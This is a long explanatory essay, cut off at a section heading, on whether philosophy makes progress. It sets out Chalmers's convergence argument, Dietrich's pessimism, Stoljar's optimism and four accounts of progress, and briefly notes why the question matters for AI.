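# Whether Philosophy Makes Progress, and What the Answer Means for the Pace and Direction of AI

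## What is being asked, and four ways to measure progress

Philosophical progress is improvement over time in what philosophy achieves. Philosophers disagree about how much of it there has been and what would count. The doubt arises because people have been arguing about free will, the relation of mind to body and the basis of morality for more than two thousand years, while mathematicians and physicists have built up many results that almost nobody in their fields disputes. The dispute belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what makes its reasoning good.

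Artificial intelligence has given the dispute practical importance. AI may speed up technology more than it speeds up thought about values, minds and rational choice. People would then have to decide what to do with new powers before they had settled the questions those decisions depend on. AI may also do some of the thinking itself. The systems in question are mostly language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from a huge body of writing to predict how a text continues, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Philosophers work almost entirely in written argument, so the output of these models can at least look like philosophy, but whether it advances philosophy depends on what counts as progress.

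### Three questions and a range of answers

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers separates three easily confused questions. The Existence Question is whether philosophy makes progress. The Comparison Question is whether it makes as much progress as science does. The Explanation Question is why it doesn't make more. Chalmers answers yes to the Existence Question and no to the Comparison Question, and he expects almost anyone deeply involved in philosophy to agree with both answers.

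Chalmers measures progress by collective convergence to the truth, and he compares philosophy with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Convergence means that a growing share of a field's members give the same answer to a question. He applies this measure to the "big questions", those that philosophers of a given time regard as central, and he takes the list from the start of the period under study. A list drawn up at the end would favor questions that are still disputed, since disagreement is a large part of what makes a question big.

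*Thinking about Progress*, by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, places published views of philosophy's progress on a scale from none to ample. Eric Dietrich thinks philosophy has made no progress. Chalmers thinks it has made some, though less than the sciences. Daniel Stoljar thinks it has made about as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and Herman Cappelen thinks it has answered all its big questions.

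"No progress" can mean that philosophers have advanced on no topic at all, which a single counterexample would refute. For example, David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probability of a conditional ("if A, then B") cannot in general equal the probability of B given A, and even pessimists tend to grant that this was a step forward. "No progress" can also mean that gains on some topics are cancelled by losses on others. One example can't refute this second claim, which Dellsén and colleagues consider a real and disturbing possibility.

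They also think the positions on the scale are hard to compare, because most people who hold them never say what progress would consist in. Optimists tend to point out that philosophers have done something sufficient for progress, while pessimists point out that philosophers have not done something necessary for it. Both can be right about every example and still disagree about whether philosophy makes progress.

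### Questions that nobody can check

Philosophy contrasts with science partly because of the kind of question it asks. A verifiable question has an answer that people can check by proof, by experiment or by waiting for later events. Examples are whether a theorem follows from the axioms, whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and who will win an election. Whether it is wrong to lie to a dying friend is unverifiable in this sense. The distinction does not exactly match the one between philosophy and science, since Lewis's result has a proof and physicists have long disagreed about how to interpret quantum mechanics. But most of the big philosophical questions are unverifiable, and Chalmers observes that proof and experiment can compel agreement in a way that philosophical argument cannot.

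Without an outside check, philosophers often work towards reflective equilibrium, a state reached by adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Someone might begin with the principle that lying is always wrong, then consider a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Lying seems right there, so they add an exception to the principle. They then test the amended principle against new cases, and sometimes revise their judgement about a case instead of the principle. But two careful people who start from different judgements may each reach a stable fit and still contradict each other.

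Helen Beebee accepts this consequence and makes it the goal. Her view, equilibrism, builds on a remark of Lewis's. It holds that philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of views remain coherent under examination, and that asking which set is true yields no further progress. In *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, Dellsén, Firing and colleagues object that philosophy could then progress while its theories became radically less accurate. That seems hard to accept, at least for anyone who came to philosophy wanting to know whether lying is wrong.

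### Four accounts, borrowed from the study of science

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what scientific progress is. Dellsén and colleagues apply four accounts from that debate to philosophy, because anyone who holds that philosophy progresses less than physics needs a measure that applies to both. They do not choose among the four. Yafeng Shan has argued that the research on science does not help with philosophy and that philosophy needs no concept of progress, and Norton (2023) replies to him in *Why philosophy needs a concept of progress*.

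All four accounts concern cognitive progress. Better funding or fairer hiring would improve philosophy too, but not in this sense. The accounts are also about what progress is rather than what causes it. On most of them, a very useful new logical notation could still count only as a cause of later progress.

**Truthlikeness.** Karl Popper proposed that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. His proposal allows a false theory to count as progress, unlike the more obvious view that a field progresses when its members discover truths. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* uses the history of the atom to explain why this matters. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J.J. Thomson proposed that they contain electrons spread through a positive mass. Ernest Rutherford placed most of the mass in a nucleus, and Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons have fixed energies. Each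 theory is false, yet nobody would want to reverse any of the steps. Popper's own definition of closeness could not rank one false theory above another, as his proposal required, so Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie developed a replacement.

On the truthlikeness account, philosophy progresses when the theories philosophers accept become more truthlike. Truthlikeness is defined using all the ways the world might be, so far as a given language can describe them, exactly one of which is the actual world. A theory rules out some of these possibilities and leaves others open, and its truthlikeness is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the open ones resemble the actual world. In Oddie's version, that number is a plain average of how closely each open possibility resembles it.

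Suppose fish, crabs and bees can all feel pain. According to Theory A, fish and crabs can but bees cannot. According to Theory B, only fish can. Both theories are false, but A is right about two of the three animals and scores 2/3, while B is right about one and scores 1/3. A community that moves from B to A has made progress, even though A is also false.

Now add a cautious theory C: at least one of the three animals can feel pain. C is true. It leaves open seven of the eight possible combinations of answers, which between them contain 12 right answers out of 21, so C scores 4/7, or about 0.57. The false theory A beats it. This is deliberate, because truthlikeness rewards informativeness as well as accuracy. Dellsén and colleagues give an ethical case of the same shape. "Lying is sometimes wrong" is very safe. "Lying is wrong whenever some alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure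 over pain" may be false and still capture more of the truth about lying. (The comparison assumes that there are moral facts for a theory to be close to, which some philosophers deny.)

David Miller objects that the score depends on the language in which the questions are asked. We can keep the question about bees but replace the other two with "are crabs like bees in this respect?" and "are fish like bees in this respect?" The new questions carry exactly the same information as the old ones, and the true answers are again yes, yes and yes. Theory A now gets every answer wrong, since on A bees feel nothing and both crabs and fish differ from them. Theory B gets one right, because on B crabs and bees are alike, so B now ranks above A. A defender can reply that one language is the proper one for the comparison, but it is doubtful that such a language exists, and harder still to know which it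 is.

**Problem-solving.** Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan tried to define scientific progress without appealing to truth. On Laudan's account, a science progresses when its unsolved problems become fewer and less important by the standards of its own research tradition, the shared assumptions that determine what counts as a problem or a solution. Scientists can therefore make progress by solving a problem or by deciding that it never mattered much. Physicists before Newton worried about how gravity could act across empty space, and Newton's followers set the question aside. On this account, both that decision and Einstein's later answer were progress.

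Alexander Bird's counterexample is the medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If Oresme had adopted a theory that explained this supposed effect, he would have solved a problem by his own standards, but it is hard to see that as an advance. Laudan accepted such cases because he thought nobody could tell whether a theory was true or even nearer the truth. In philosophy, it is also unclear which tradition's standards should apply. Analytic philosophers, who dominate English-speaking departments, disagree among themselves about which problems matter most. If each philosopher judges alone, one with lax standards can truthfully report great progress while a stricter colleague truthfully reports none.

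**Knowledge.** Bird himself proposed in 2007 that science progresses exactly when knowledge accumulates. Knowledge requires at least justified true belief, so a lucky guess is not enough. Bird asks readers to imagine scientists who come to accept a true theory without adequate evidence. Truthlikeness has increased, but he thinks science has clearly not progressed. Other philosophers have repeatedly challenged that intuition, and it does not seem to be widely shared.

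Applied to philosophy, this account may require more than philosophers can supply. When a valid argument has an unwelcome conclusion, an opponent can usually reject one of its premises without giving up much else, which Chalmers calls premise deniability. Someone who measures philosophical progress by knowledge must therefore explain how philosophical theories are ever justified, or accept that progress is rare.

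**Understanding.** Dellsén proposed in 2016 that science progresses when people become better able to explain or predict something correctly. On this account, truths that help with neither, such as chance correlations, add nothing. A deliberate simplification can still add a lot. For example, some philosophers model a reasoner as having infinitely precise degrees of confidence. No actual person has them, but the model helps to explain how sure we should be of two claims together, given how sure we are of each.

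Dellsén and colleagues, in the later paper with Firing, turn this into a full account for philosophy. They hold that understanding a thing means representing accurately and comprehensively what it depends on and what depends on it. On their account, philosophy progresses when research puts people in a position to understand more, normally because someone has published it. They adapt a case of Bird's to explain the phrase "in a position to". A scientist publishes a discovery and dies, the few people who read the paper die or forget it, and years later a researcher in a related field finds it in an index. It would be odd to say that the field lost ground during the years when nobody was aware of the discovery.

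On this account, understanding needs no justification. This is awkward, because a published guess that happened to be correct would count as progress, however poor the reasons behind it. Dellsén and colleagues reply that justification is usually how people reach better theories, but is not part of what makes those theories better. That is a fair reply when a later test can weed out bad guesses. But when answers cannot be verified, people may have no way to recognise the progress they have made.

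### One refutation, four verdicts

Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) attacked a definition of knowledge that he found, in slightly different words, in the work of Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. Under this definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

In Gettier's example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know that he does. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he plainly does not know it, so the definition is wrong.

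This was a gain when progress is measured by knowledge. Philosophers learned that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, and they lost no knowledge by giving up the old definition, because it was false. Premise deniability is only a small problem here, since hardly anyone wants to insist that Smith knows. Peter van Inwagen, who thinks there is almost no thesis on which philosophers agree, suggests that this thesis about justified true belief may be an exception.

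Measuring progress by understanding gives a similar result. Dellsén and colleagues break the old definition of knowledge into four claims: knowledge depends on truth, on belief, on justification, and on nothing else. Gettier put his readers in a position to see that the fourth claim is mistaken. That improved their understanding as soon as his paper was published, before anyone had said what else knowledge depends on.

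The episode looks more like a setback by the standard of problem-solving. Philosophers who accepted the definition had, by their own standards, solved the problem of what knowledge is, and Gettier reopened it. PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem*, a guide to the literature, describes a stream of attempts to save the definition from such cases, and arguments that they fail. The episode looks better only if the problem is redescribed. If the problem was only whether knowledge is justified true belief, Gettier solved it. The problem-solving account leaves the choice of description to the research tradition.

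Truthlikeness is the hardest measure to apply, and Miller's objection matters here because the result depends on what is scored. Suppose we score the four claims just listed, and that truth, belief and justification really are necessary for knowledge. The old definition has three claims right. Philosophers who kept those three and added "but something more is needed" have four right, so they moved closer to the truth. Suppose instead that we score answers to whether particular beliefs are knowledge. The old definition gives the correct answer for almost any belief one is likely to meet, while "something more is needed" gives no answer for any justified true belief. In a parallel example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that the number of planets is not nine may be true, but it is arguably further from the whole truth than the false claim that there are nine. Scored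 this way, refuting the old definition without replacing it could even have been a step back, which philosophers reversed only when they proposed new definitions. One of these defines knowledge as justified true belief whose truth is not due to luck, and Dellsén and colleagues find it plausibly closer to the truth than the original.

Someone who counts Gettier's 1963 paper as a clear gain still has to say how large the gain was. Chalmers counts the rejection of the old definition of knowledge, as justified true belief, among philosophy's real points of convergence. But he classes it as a smaller, negative result, because philosophers learned only that this definition was wrong. He can accept Gettier's argument in full and still hold that the big questions are about as unsettled as they were before.

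## The case that philosophy makes little or no progress

Chalmers grants that philosophers learned something from Gettier, but other pessimists grant less. Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, takes the most extreme view. In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), he claims that philosophy is exactly what it was three thousand years ago, apart from a surface of modern logic and language.

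### No progress at all

Dietrich thinks philosophical disputes pass unsettled from one generation to the next. In his department, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, keep presenting arguments to colleagues who think some actions are wrong whatever their results. The colleagues draw new distinctions and find false premises, the consequentialists start again, and nobody ever changes sides. Dietrich does not think philosophers are more stubborn than scientists. Einstein apparently died believing that quantum mechanics was wrong, and Henri Poincaré never accepted Georg Cantor's theory of infinite numbers. Scientific disputes end anyway, because the next generation takes up the better theory.

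To show the difference, he imagines Aristotle arriving on a modern campus, able to speak English. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and that an astronaut has checked this on the Moon. He also learns that the same equations describe a falling apple and the Moon's orbit, though equations and orbits are themselves new to him. In other classes he learns that the Milky Way is not in the atmosphere, as he had concluded, and that he was wrong about spontaneous generation. He faints several times. Then he goes to a metaphysics lecture about essences, understands it completely, and raises his hand to discuss some errors. In an ethics class he recognises "virtue ethics" immediately and thinks the professor has left out crucial details.

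Dietrich needs readers to find this story at least slightly plausible, because those who do have already noticed that Aristotle's science is only of historical interest while his philosophy still competes with ours. He sees the same pattern in what people read. Physicists, he says, don't read Einstein's 1905 papers, because they accept relativity and teach it in clearer mathematics. Philosophers still read Frege and Wittgenstein closely and argue about what they meant, because they find the theories interesting and important but don't regard them as true.

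The story depends a good deal on which classes Aristotle attends. Modern metaphysicians use a family of logics that Dietrich himself says Aristotle could not have imagined, and Aristotle would be lost in a class on them. Even the ethics class should shock him, because he argued in his *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and few if any people in the room would agree.

Dietrich anticipates the point about slavery. He accepts that society has progressed, but he credits activists and political leaders, and says philosophers had to catch up with them. He allows a few exceptions, such as Mill on women's rights. He also thinks philosophers have failed at their own part of the job, which is to explain why slavery is wrong. Even the consequentialists in his department give several different explanations.

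But philosophers' views can improve even if philosophers don't deserve the credit. If progress consists in accepting theories closer to the truth, it doesn't matter that the pressure to change came from outside philosophy. Chalmers says philosophers may have converged on the question of whether all people are equal because society did, and he counts such cases as evidence against the view that there has been no progress. Dietrich's second point is harder to answer. "Slavery is wrong" is a better answer to a moral question than Aristotle's, but the theories meant to explain why it is wrong remain as contested as Dietrich says.

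He has less to say about new concepts. Philosophers often cite possible worlds or supervenience to him as an advance. Supervenience is the idea that things of one kind, such as minds, cannot differ without a difference in things of another kind, such as brains. He replies by asking where the true theories are. Some philosophers have assured him that Kant's ethics is true, with some fixes, and others that Mill's is. He concludes that his colleagues have a version of anosognosia, a condition in which, for example, a paralysed patient denies being paralysed. The diagnosis is a joke with a serious point, but it adds no evidence, since it is correct only if there has been no progress. His remaining reply is to demand theories that nearly all philosophers accept as true, which new concepts alone do not provide.

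John Shand takes a similar position in *Philosophy Makes No Progress, So What Is the Point of It?* (2017). He denies that philosophy has a growing body of well-established knowledge like that of science and mathematics. In philosophy, he says, nobody ever definitively establishes or refutes a view.

### Theories that come back

A less sweeping argument is that philosophical theories keep some defenders even after other philosophers reject them. James Sterba, whom Dietrich quotes, points out that nobody now defends Ptolemy's astronomy as the best account of how the planets move, while the ethical theories of Aristotle, Kant and Mill each have living defenders who consider them the best. Sterba was writing only about ethics, but Dietrich extends the point to metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. Dellsén and colleagues find related arguments in Peter Slezak and in Ward Jones, who contributed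 to Blackford and Broderick's collection on philosophical progress, *Philosophy's future* (2018).

Arthur Lovejoy had made a related complaint in his 1916 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He said that one generation's fashionable theory becomes the next generation's discredited error, and that a third generation takes it up again, perhaps as a new discovery. This is worse than a theory never losing its supporters, because such a theory might have deserved them, while philosophers who rediscover a rejected theory may have forgotten why their predecessors rejected it.

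Scientists revive theories too. Dietrich's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. It disappeared from evolutionary biology in the late 1960s, and biologists including Dietrich's colleague David Sloan Wilson have since brought it back. Dietrich compares this with a case from philosophy. Philosophers used to think that water is H2O only contingently, meaning that it could have been something else, because chemists had to discover what it was. In 1970 Saul Kripke argued that this was confused, because "water" and "H2O" name the same stuff in every possible situation, so water could not have been anything else. Dietrich calls this a demolition, but he adds that contingent identity has made a comeback, citing a paper from 1975.

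The argument is about how often each field revives its discarded theories, and one revival in each can't show which does so more often. Still, it is hard to believe that the rates are equal, since nobody expects astronomers to return to Ptolemy's Earth-centered model.

A better reply is that philosophers seldom revive a theory unchanged. Utilitarianism, for example, is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. A familiar objection describes a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one and sharing out the organs. Simple utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should do it, which most people regard as a good reason to reject the theory. Two-level utilitarianism avoids the objection because it implies that people should follow ordinary rules, such as the rule against killing patients, and use consequences to choose the rules. Chalmers says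 that philosophers usually discard the crude version of a view and develop a sophisticated one in this way. He calls the result "negative progress", since each argument eliminates a small part of the available positions. But he also says that arguments rarely eliminate a major general view. Philosophers have largely abandoned the simplest utilitarianism, but they still disagree about whether some version of the theory is true.

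A topic can also keep its name while its questions change, so someone who looks only at the name will see a debate that never ends. A blog essay published by Oxford University Press (2018) gives the philosophy of history as an example. Philosophers still discuss history, but the interesting questions are now quite different, and some concern what sort of thing a historical entity is.

Agnes Callard has another explanation for why philosophers keep reading old books. In excerpts that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Agnes Callard on why there is progress in philosophy* (2018), she argues that past philosophy has shaped ordinary thought so thoroughly that it makes up much of how we think. On this view, we read Aristotle and Maimonides because philosophy has made so much progress. Callard would also replace the test of agreement with the question of whether someone who wants to do philosophy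 is better placed today than she would have been 10, 100 or 1,000 years ago, and she says the answer is certainly yes. Her explanation for reading old books is a good answer to Dietrich's point about reading lists but a weaker one to Sterba's, because it explains why we would want to understand Aristotle but not why able philosophers still think he was right and Mill was wrong.

### A settled body of theory

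Peter van Inwagen's comparison with physics avoids most of these replies. In a 2004 passage that Chalmers quotes, he concedes that experts at the cutting edge of particle physics disagree about fundamentals much as philosophers do. But behind that edge, physicists have a large body of theory they can use without controversy, and measurements they know to be accurate within stated limits. He writes, "The cutting edge of philosophy, however, is pretty much the whole of it."

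To answer van Inwagen, an optimist has to identify a body of settled results in philosophy like the one in physics. Pointing to physicists' disputes over quantum mechanics doesn't answer him, because physics has settled results despite those disputes.

Some optimists say that philosophers agree more than people notice. Bryan Frances argues that philosophers don't discuss uncontroversial claims because there is nothing to debate. Tim Maudlin similarly says that the few who refuse to converge get much more attention than the many who converge. That is probably true, but it should also be true of physics, and physicists can still point to the agreement in their textbooks.

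Chalmers tried to find out what would go into such a textbook for philosophy by asking philosophers, in an informal internet survey, for arguments that nearly everyone in the field regards as establishing their conclusions. Suggestions included the organ case against simple utilitarianism, Bertrand Russell's refutation of one of the basic laws in Frege's system of logic, and the "perfect actor", who behaves exactly as if he were in pain but feels nothing, so that being in pain cannot simply be a matter of behaviour. There were many others, so philosophers do seem to have a body of fairly settled results. But the great majority show that some specific view is false. Van Inwagen expected this, writing that if philosophers agree on any thesis, it is a negative one. Such results are much less useful to a person who wants to know what she owes her children than settled physics is to an engineer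 building a bridge, because they mostly rule theories out.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers takes van Inwagen's contrast as his starting point and turns it into an argument with two premises:

1. Philosophers have not converged to a large degree on the big questions.
2. If they have not, then they have not converged to a large degree on true answers to those questions.
3. So they have not converged to a large degree on true answers to the big questions.

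Chalmers counts convergence as "large" only if it matches the convergence in mathematics and the natural sciences on their own big questions over the same period. The first premise is therefore that philosophers have converged less than mathematicians and scientists, and the conclusion is that they have converged less on the truth. The second premise links these two comparisons, so it could be false even though people can't converge on the truth without converging.

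One field can converge less than another overall but more on the truth. Suppose physics and philosophy each have one big yes-or-no question. Over a century, the share of physicists who give their field's leading answer rises by 50 percentage points, and the share of philosophers who give theirs rises by 10. If the physicists' answer is false and the philosophers' is true, philosophers have converged less than physicists but more on the truth. In this case the first premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the second premise must be false.

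Chalmers thinks our situation is not like that. He only has to assume that when scientists converge, they are at least as likely as philosophers to converge on the truth. Few people will deny this, but a well-known difficulty is that most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false. Chalmers offers two ways around it. One is to pose the big questions as choices between a few broad options that cover all the possibilities. Dalton and his successors, for example, were wrong about what atoms are like but right that matter is made of them. The other is to measure how far apart answers are, so that agreement on a nearly true theory counts as a kind of convergence to the truth.

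The first premise is an empirical claim. Chalmers supports it with a 2009 survey of philosophers' views and a comparison between the problems David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 and those Russell discussed in a 1912 philosophy book. He admits that a proper test would need similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, for both philosophy and the sciences, and that nobody carried them out.

One objection to the first premise is that physics was once part of philosophy, so philosophers should get credit for what physicists settled. Chalmers answers that we can measure progress from 1809 or 1909, after the two fields had separated. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics left philosophy later, but he thinks the questions they resolved were a small fraction of philosophy's big questions at the time. Another objection is that some scientific questions, such as how life began, also remain open.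 Chalmers agrees, but replies that scientists have settled enough of the others to leave a clear difference between science and philosophy.

A subtler objection is that scientists may have agreed more to begin with. If so, they might have converged less than philosophers even though they agree more now. Chalmers finds this implausible, partly because he favours a measure that gives extra weight to near-unanimity, so that a rise from 79% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 40% to 60%. Squaring the shares, for example, would make the first rise 0.36 and the second 0.20. Such a measure helps the sciences. It is reasonable if the aim is a result that a whole field can rely on, but someone who thinks forming a majority matters just as much could fairly object.

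The most direct reply to the whole argument is that its conclusion is true but doesn't show how much progress there has been. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress* that a field can progress while disagreement grows. Suppose again, as in the earlier example about animal pain, that fish, crabs and bees all feel pain, and that every philosopher begins by thinking that only fish do. Later, half of them come to think that only fish and crabs do, and the other half that only fish and bees do. Agreement has fallen from 100% to 50%, but each philosopher is now right about two animals instead of one.

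Dellsén and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this reply. While the disagreement lasts, people will often be unable to tell which changes were progress, and some changes will have been steps backwards. They add that whether we have made progress is a separate question from whether we can tell. That is correct, but it does not help anyone who needs to act on the answer.

### Four concessions

Chalmers would not be very troubled by the reply, because he doesn't equate progress with convergence to the truth. He thinks philosophy can realise many values, of which truth is one and perhaps the primary one. His thesis is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions. He then drops the thesis's requirements one at a time to show what kinds of progress it allows.

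The word "large" matters in the thesis because Chalmers thinks there has been modest convergence. Philosophers appear to have moved a long way towards atheism and a shorter way towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. On the optimistic assumption that such shifts were towards the truth, he suggests that 10–20% more philosophers may have had true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809 about the big questions of 1809. A theist, however, would consider the shift towards atheism a move away from the truth.

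Dropping "collective" allows for progress by individuals and small groups. On his optimistic days, Chalmers can convince himself that he has got closer to the truth on many of the big questions. A whole school may have done so too, such as the logical empiricists, who wanted philosophy to follow the standards of science. But other philosophers did not come to agree with them, and Chalmers argues that this matters because we value collective knowledge. One person may know an answer that others reject, but a community does not know it if its experts seriously disagree, except perhaps in special cases, such as when everyone defers to the people who do know.

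The word "big" excludes philosophers' most successful results, such as Gettier's refutation, Lewis's proof about conditionals, and many claims of the form "if you accept this view, you must also accept that one". Chalmers allows that in these areas philosophers have largely converged to the truth and gained a great deal of collective knowledge.

Philosophers can advance on the big questions without converging on true answers. They now understand the issues much better and have developed new positions, new methods and better arguments. Persson reaches a similar position in *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy*, though his reasons are gloomier. He thinks the point of philosophy is to establish a rational consensus on its main questions, and that philosophers cannot do this because their arguments are bound to be inconclusive. They do produce finer and finer distinctions, which he calls "a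 sort of progress". But he worries that when arguments cannot settle which of the resulting options is right, philosophers may choose according to their personalities. Chalmers also values these kinds of progress, but he thinks settling for them means aiming lower, since many people took up philosophy because they wanted answers.

### Does the extreme view survive?

Taken literally, Dietrich's claim is inconsistent with the third concession. He says that philosophy has not progressed at all, and when colleagues point to new concepts, he asks for widespread agreement on true theories. Philosophers widely accept Gettier's refutation, and Dietrich gives no reason to think they are wrong. Shand's version also fails, because Lewis's proof about conditionals definitively refutes a philosophical view.

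Dietrich could reply that only positive theories count as progress. But he would then need to explain why discovering that a theory is false is not an improvement, when physicists count the discovery that light does not travel through an ether as one. He could also say that losses elsewhere cancel philosophers' gains. That might be true, but he would have to identify the losses. The return of contingent identity is a poor candidate, because since 1970 its defenders have had to answer Kripke.

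Dietrich's claim that philosophy *cannot* progress also has a problem. He argues that every philosophical problem involves a clash between equally plausible points of view. He develops this explanation from a similar theory of Thomas Nagel's, and rejects Colin McGinn's suggestion that the problems are soluble but beyond human minds. He admits that his explanation is itself philosophy and says it will convince almost nobody. If it is correct and he has good reason to believe it, at least one philosopher has discovered something important about philosophy, but if he has no good reason to believe it, he has shown at most that philosophers have failed so far.

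The extreme view is strongest when restricted to positive answers to the big questions. It then differs from Chalmers's view only in that he thinks there has been less progress than in the sciences, rather than none. Chalmers denies that there has been large convergence to the truth but allows that there has been modest convergence, which is the evidence against the extreme view. His clearest case is the shift towards atheism. Dietrich could reply, as he did about slavery, that philosophers were following a change in the wider society, and he could add that a sizeable minority still disagrees. A deeper problem is that the shift counts as convergence to the truth only if there is no god, which is itself one of the big questions. A theist and an atheist could agree about how philosophers' opinions have changed since 1809 and still disagree about whether the change was progress.

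## The case that philosophy does make progress

An optimist can avoid the dispute over which shifts of opinion were progress by asking instead whether philosophers have solved their problems. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar argues for what he calls reasonable optimism: philosophers have solved reasonably many of their problems in the past, so we should expect them to solve reasonably many in the future. Wittgenstein claimed much more in the preface to his *Tractatus*, where he wrote that he had essentially solved the problems of philosophy for good.

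Stoljar agrees with Chalmers that small successes don't settle the matter. In 1982 Frank Jackson argued that someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what it is like to see red, and concluded that some facts are not physical. Early critics accused him of a simple fallacy. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it doesn't follow that she knows Clark Kent can fly. Philosophers of mind have since concluded that Jackson's argument does not make this mistake, whatever else may be wrong with it. Stoljar considers that point settled but minor. He is optimistic about questions as large as the one Jackson was trying to answer, whether everything is physical.

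### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many philosophical problems, according to Stoljar, consist of three claims that conflict. One claim, which he calls a boundary thesis, sets a limit on what can be true, known or reasonably believed. Another says that a certain thing would fall outside the limit if it existed, and the last says that it does exist. One of his examples is a problem about meaning that W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. Dellsén and colleagues set it out roughly like this:

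1. There are facts about meaning.
2. If there are facts about meaning, behaviour fixes all of them.
3. If there are facts about meaning, behaviour does not fix all of them.

Claim 2, the boundary thesis, is tempting because children learn a language by observing what other people say and do, so it is hard to see what else meaning could depend on. Quine supported claim 3 with the story of a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "rabbit part still attached to a rabbit". Whenever the stranger points at one, he also points at the other, so the linguist cannot tell from the pointing which he means.

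Claims 2 and 3 would both be true if there were no facts about meaning. Quine took roughly this view, and held that nothing settles which translation is right. Another response is to reject claim 3 and look for subtler behaviour that would decide between "rabbit" and "rabbit part". Most later philosophers and cognitive scientists instead rejected claim 2, holding that behaviour doesn't have to fix meaning. In his essay for Oxford University Press, Stoljar describes this as the consensus and concludes that Quine's question of how meaning is possible, if behaviour must fix it but doesn't, has been solved.

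Solving a problem of this kind requires good reason to think that the rejected claim is false, since anyone can remove the conflict by dropping one of the claims at random. Dellsén and colleagues read Stoljar this way, and take him to mean that solving a problem is something like coming to know its solution.

Stoljar finds the same structure in a debate from the 1960s. Philosophers asked how one historical event could cause another, given that causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others then developed accounts that connect causes and laws less closely, so historical causes no longer looked impossible.

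Stoljar's most ambitious example is David Hume's problem of induction. Every emerald anyone has observed has been green, and we infer that all emeralds are green. Hume concluded that such inferences are never rational. As Stoljar and some twentieth-century commentators read him, Hume assumed that evidence supports a conclusion only if it logically guarantees it. The observed emeralds don't guarantee that the others are green. Nearly all philosophers now reject the assumption, because evidence can make a conclusion probable enough to believe without guaranteeing it. Stoljar says that without the assumption, Hume has no reason left to call induction irrational.

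This is harder to accept than the case of meaning, because Hume also discussed probable reasoning. Past emeralds make it probable that the next one will be green only if unobserved things tend to resemble observed ones. Our evidence for this tendency is that it has held in the past, and to rely on that evidence we must already trust induction. Giving up the demand for a guarantee doesn't break this circle. Stoljar could say that the circle is a separate problem, but Hume himself pointed it out, so it is not a new question that arose after his was answered.

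### Is ruling something out an answer?

Each of these solutions only rejects a claim, and van Inwagen had complained that philosophers agree on little except that certain claims are false. Stoljar replies that when three claims conflict, the only way to resolve the conflict is to reject one, so a solution that rejects nothing is impossible. He adds that rejecting a limit has a positive side, because it shows that more is possible than people had thought. D. C. Stove wrote that giving up Hume's assumption had "something of the quality of waking from a nightmare".

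The reply about conflicts is correct, but it doesn't settle how much anyone has gained. Dellsén and colleagues suggest that a negative answer can be progress, but less than we hoped for. Showing how behaviour fixes meaning would have given us the beginnings of a theory of meaning, but we can learn that behaviour doesn't fix it without learning anything about what does.

A claim is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. As Stoljar points out and Dellsén and colleagues agree, whether it contains the word "not" doesn't really matter. The negative claim "nothing travels faster than light" is far more informative than the positive claim "some things travel quickly". By this standard, we learn fairly little from rejecting claim 2, which rules out every theory on which meaning depends on behaviour alone but leaves all the theories on which it depends partly or wholly on something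 else.

Counting solved problems has another weakness. A problem of this kind exists only because people believe in a limit that turns out to be false, so philosophers could improve their record by adopting implausible limits and then abandoning them, much as Oresme could have explained what goat's blood does to diamonds. Stoljar tries to prevent this by requiring that a problem be well motivated. Dellsén and colleagues object that he doesn't say when a problem is well motivated, and suggest measuring a solution by how much it adds to what philosophers know. That seems right, though it makes the number of solved problems much less important.

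They raise a related difficulty in their later paper with Firing. Stoljar allows that there may be kinds of philosophical problem he has not described. His account can therefore identify some episodes as progress, but, as Dellsén and colleagues say, it can never show that an episode was not progress, since the episode may have solved a problem of some other kind. It also provides no way to compare how much two episodes achieved, which is the sort of comparison a pessimist makes in thinking that philosophy has progressed less than physics.

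Many people want philosophy to tell them what consciousness is or what makes an action wrong, as well as to help them escape contradictions. Stoljar thinks philosophers have done well here too. He adapts David Lewis's idea that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Such information is better when it is, among other things, correct, specific, justified, new and relevant to what the questioner wants to know. He says philosophers give the same sort of information about what things consist in.

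Stoljar's example is the view that a conscious state consists in being aware of properties rather than having them. When I look at a ripe tomato, I am aware of redness without being red. Versions of this view now dominate attempts to say what consciousness is, and most of its critics say only that it fails for some states. Moods are a plausible exception, since a gloomy person need not be aware of anything in particular. Stoljar concludes that philosophers now have better information about consciousness than they used to. The view is more specific than "consciousness is something mental", but its popularity doesn't show that it is correct. It also doesn't explain what awareness is, which is a large open question.

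### Old topics, new questions

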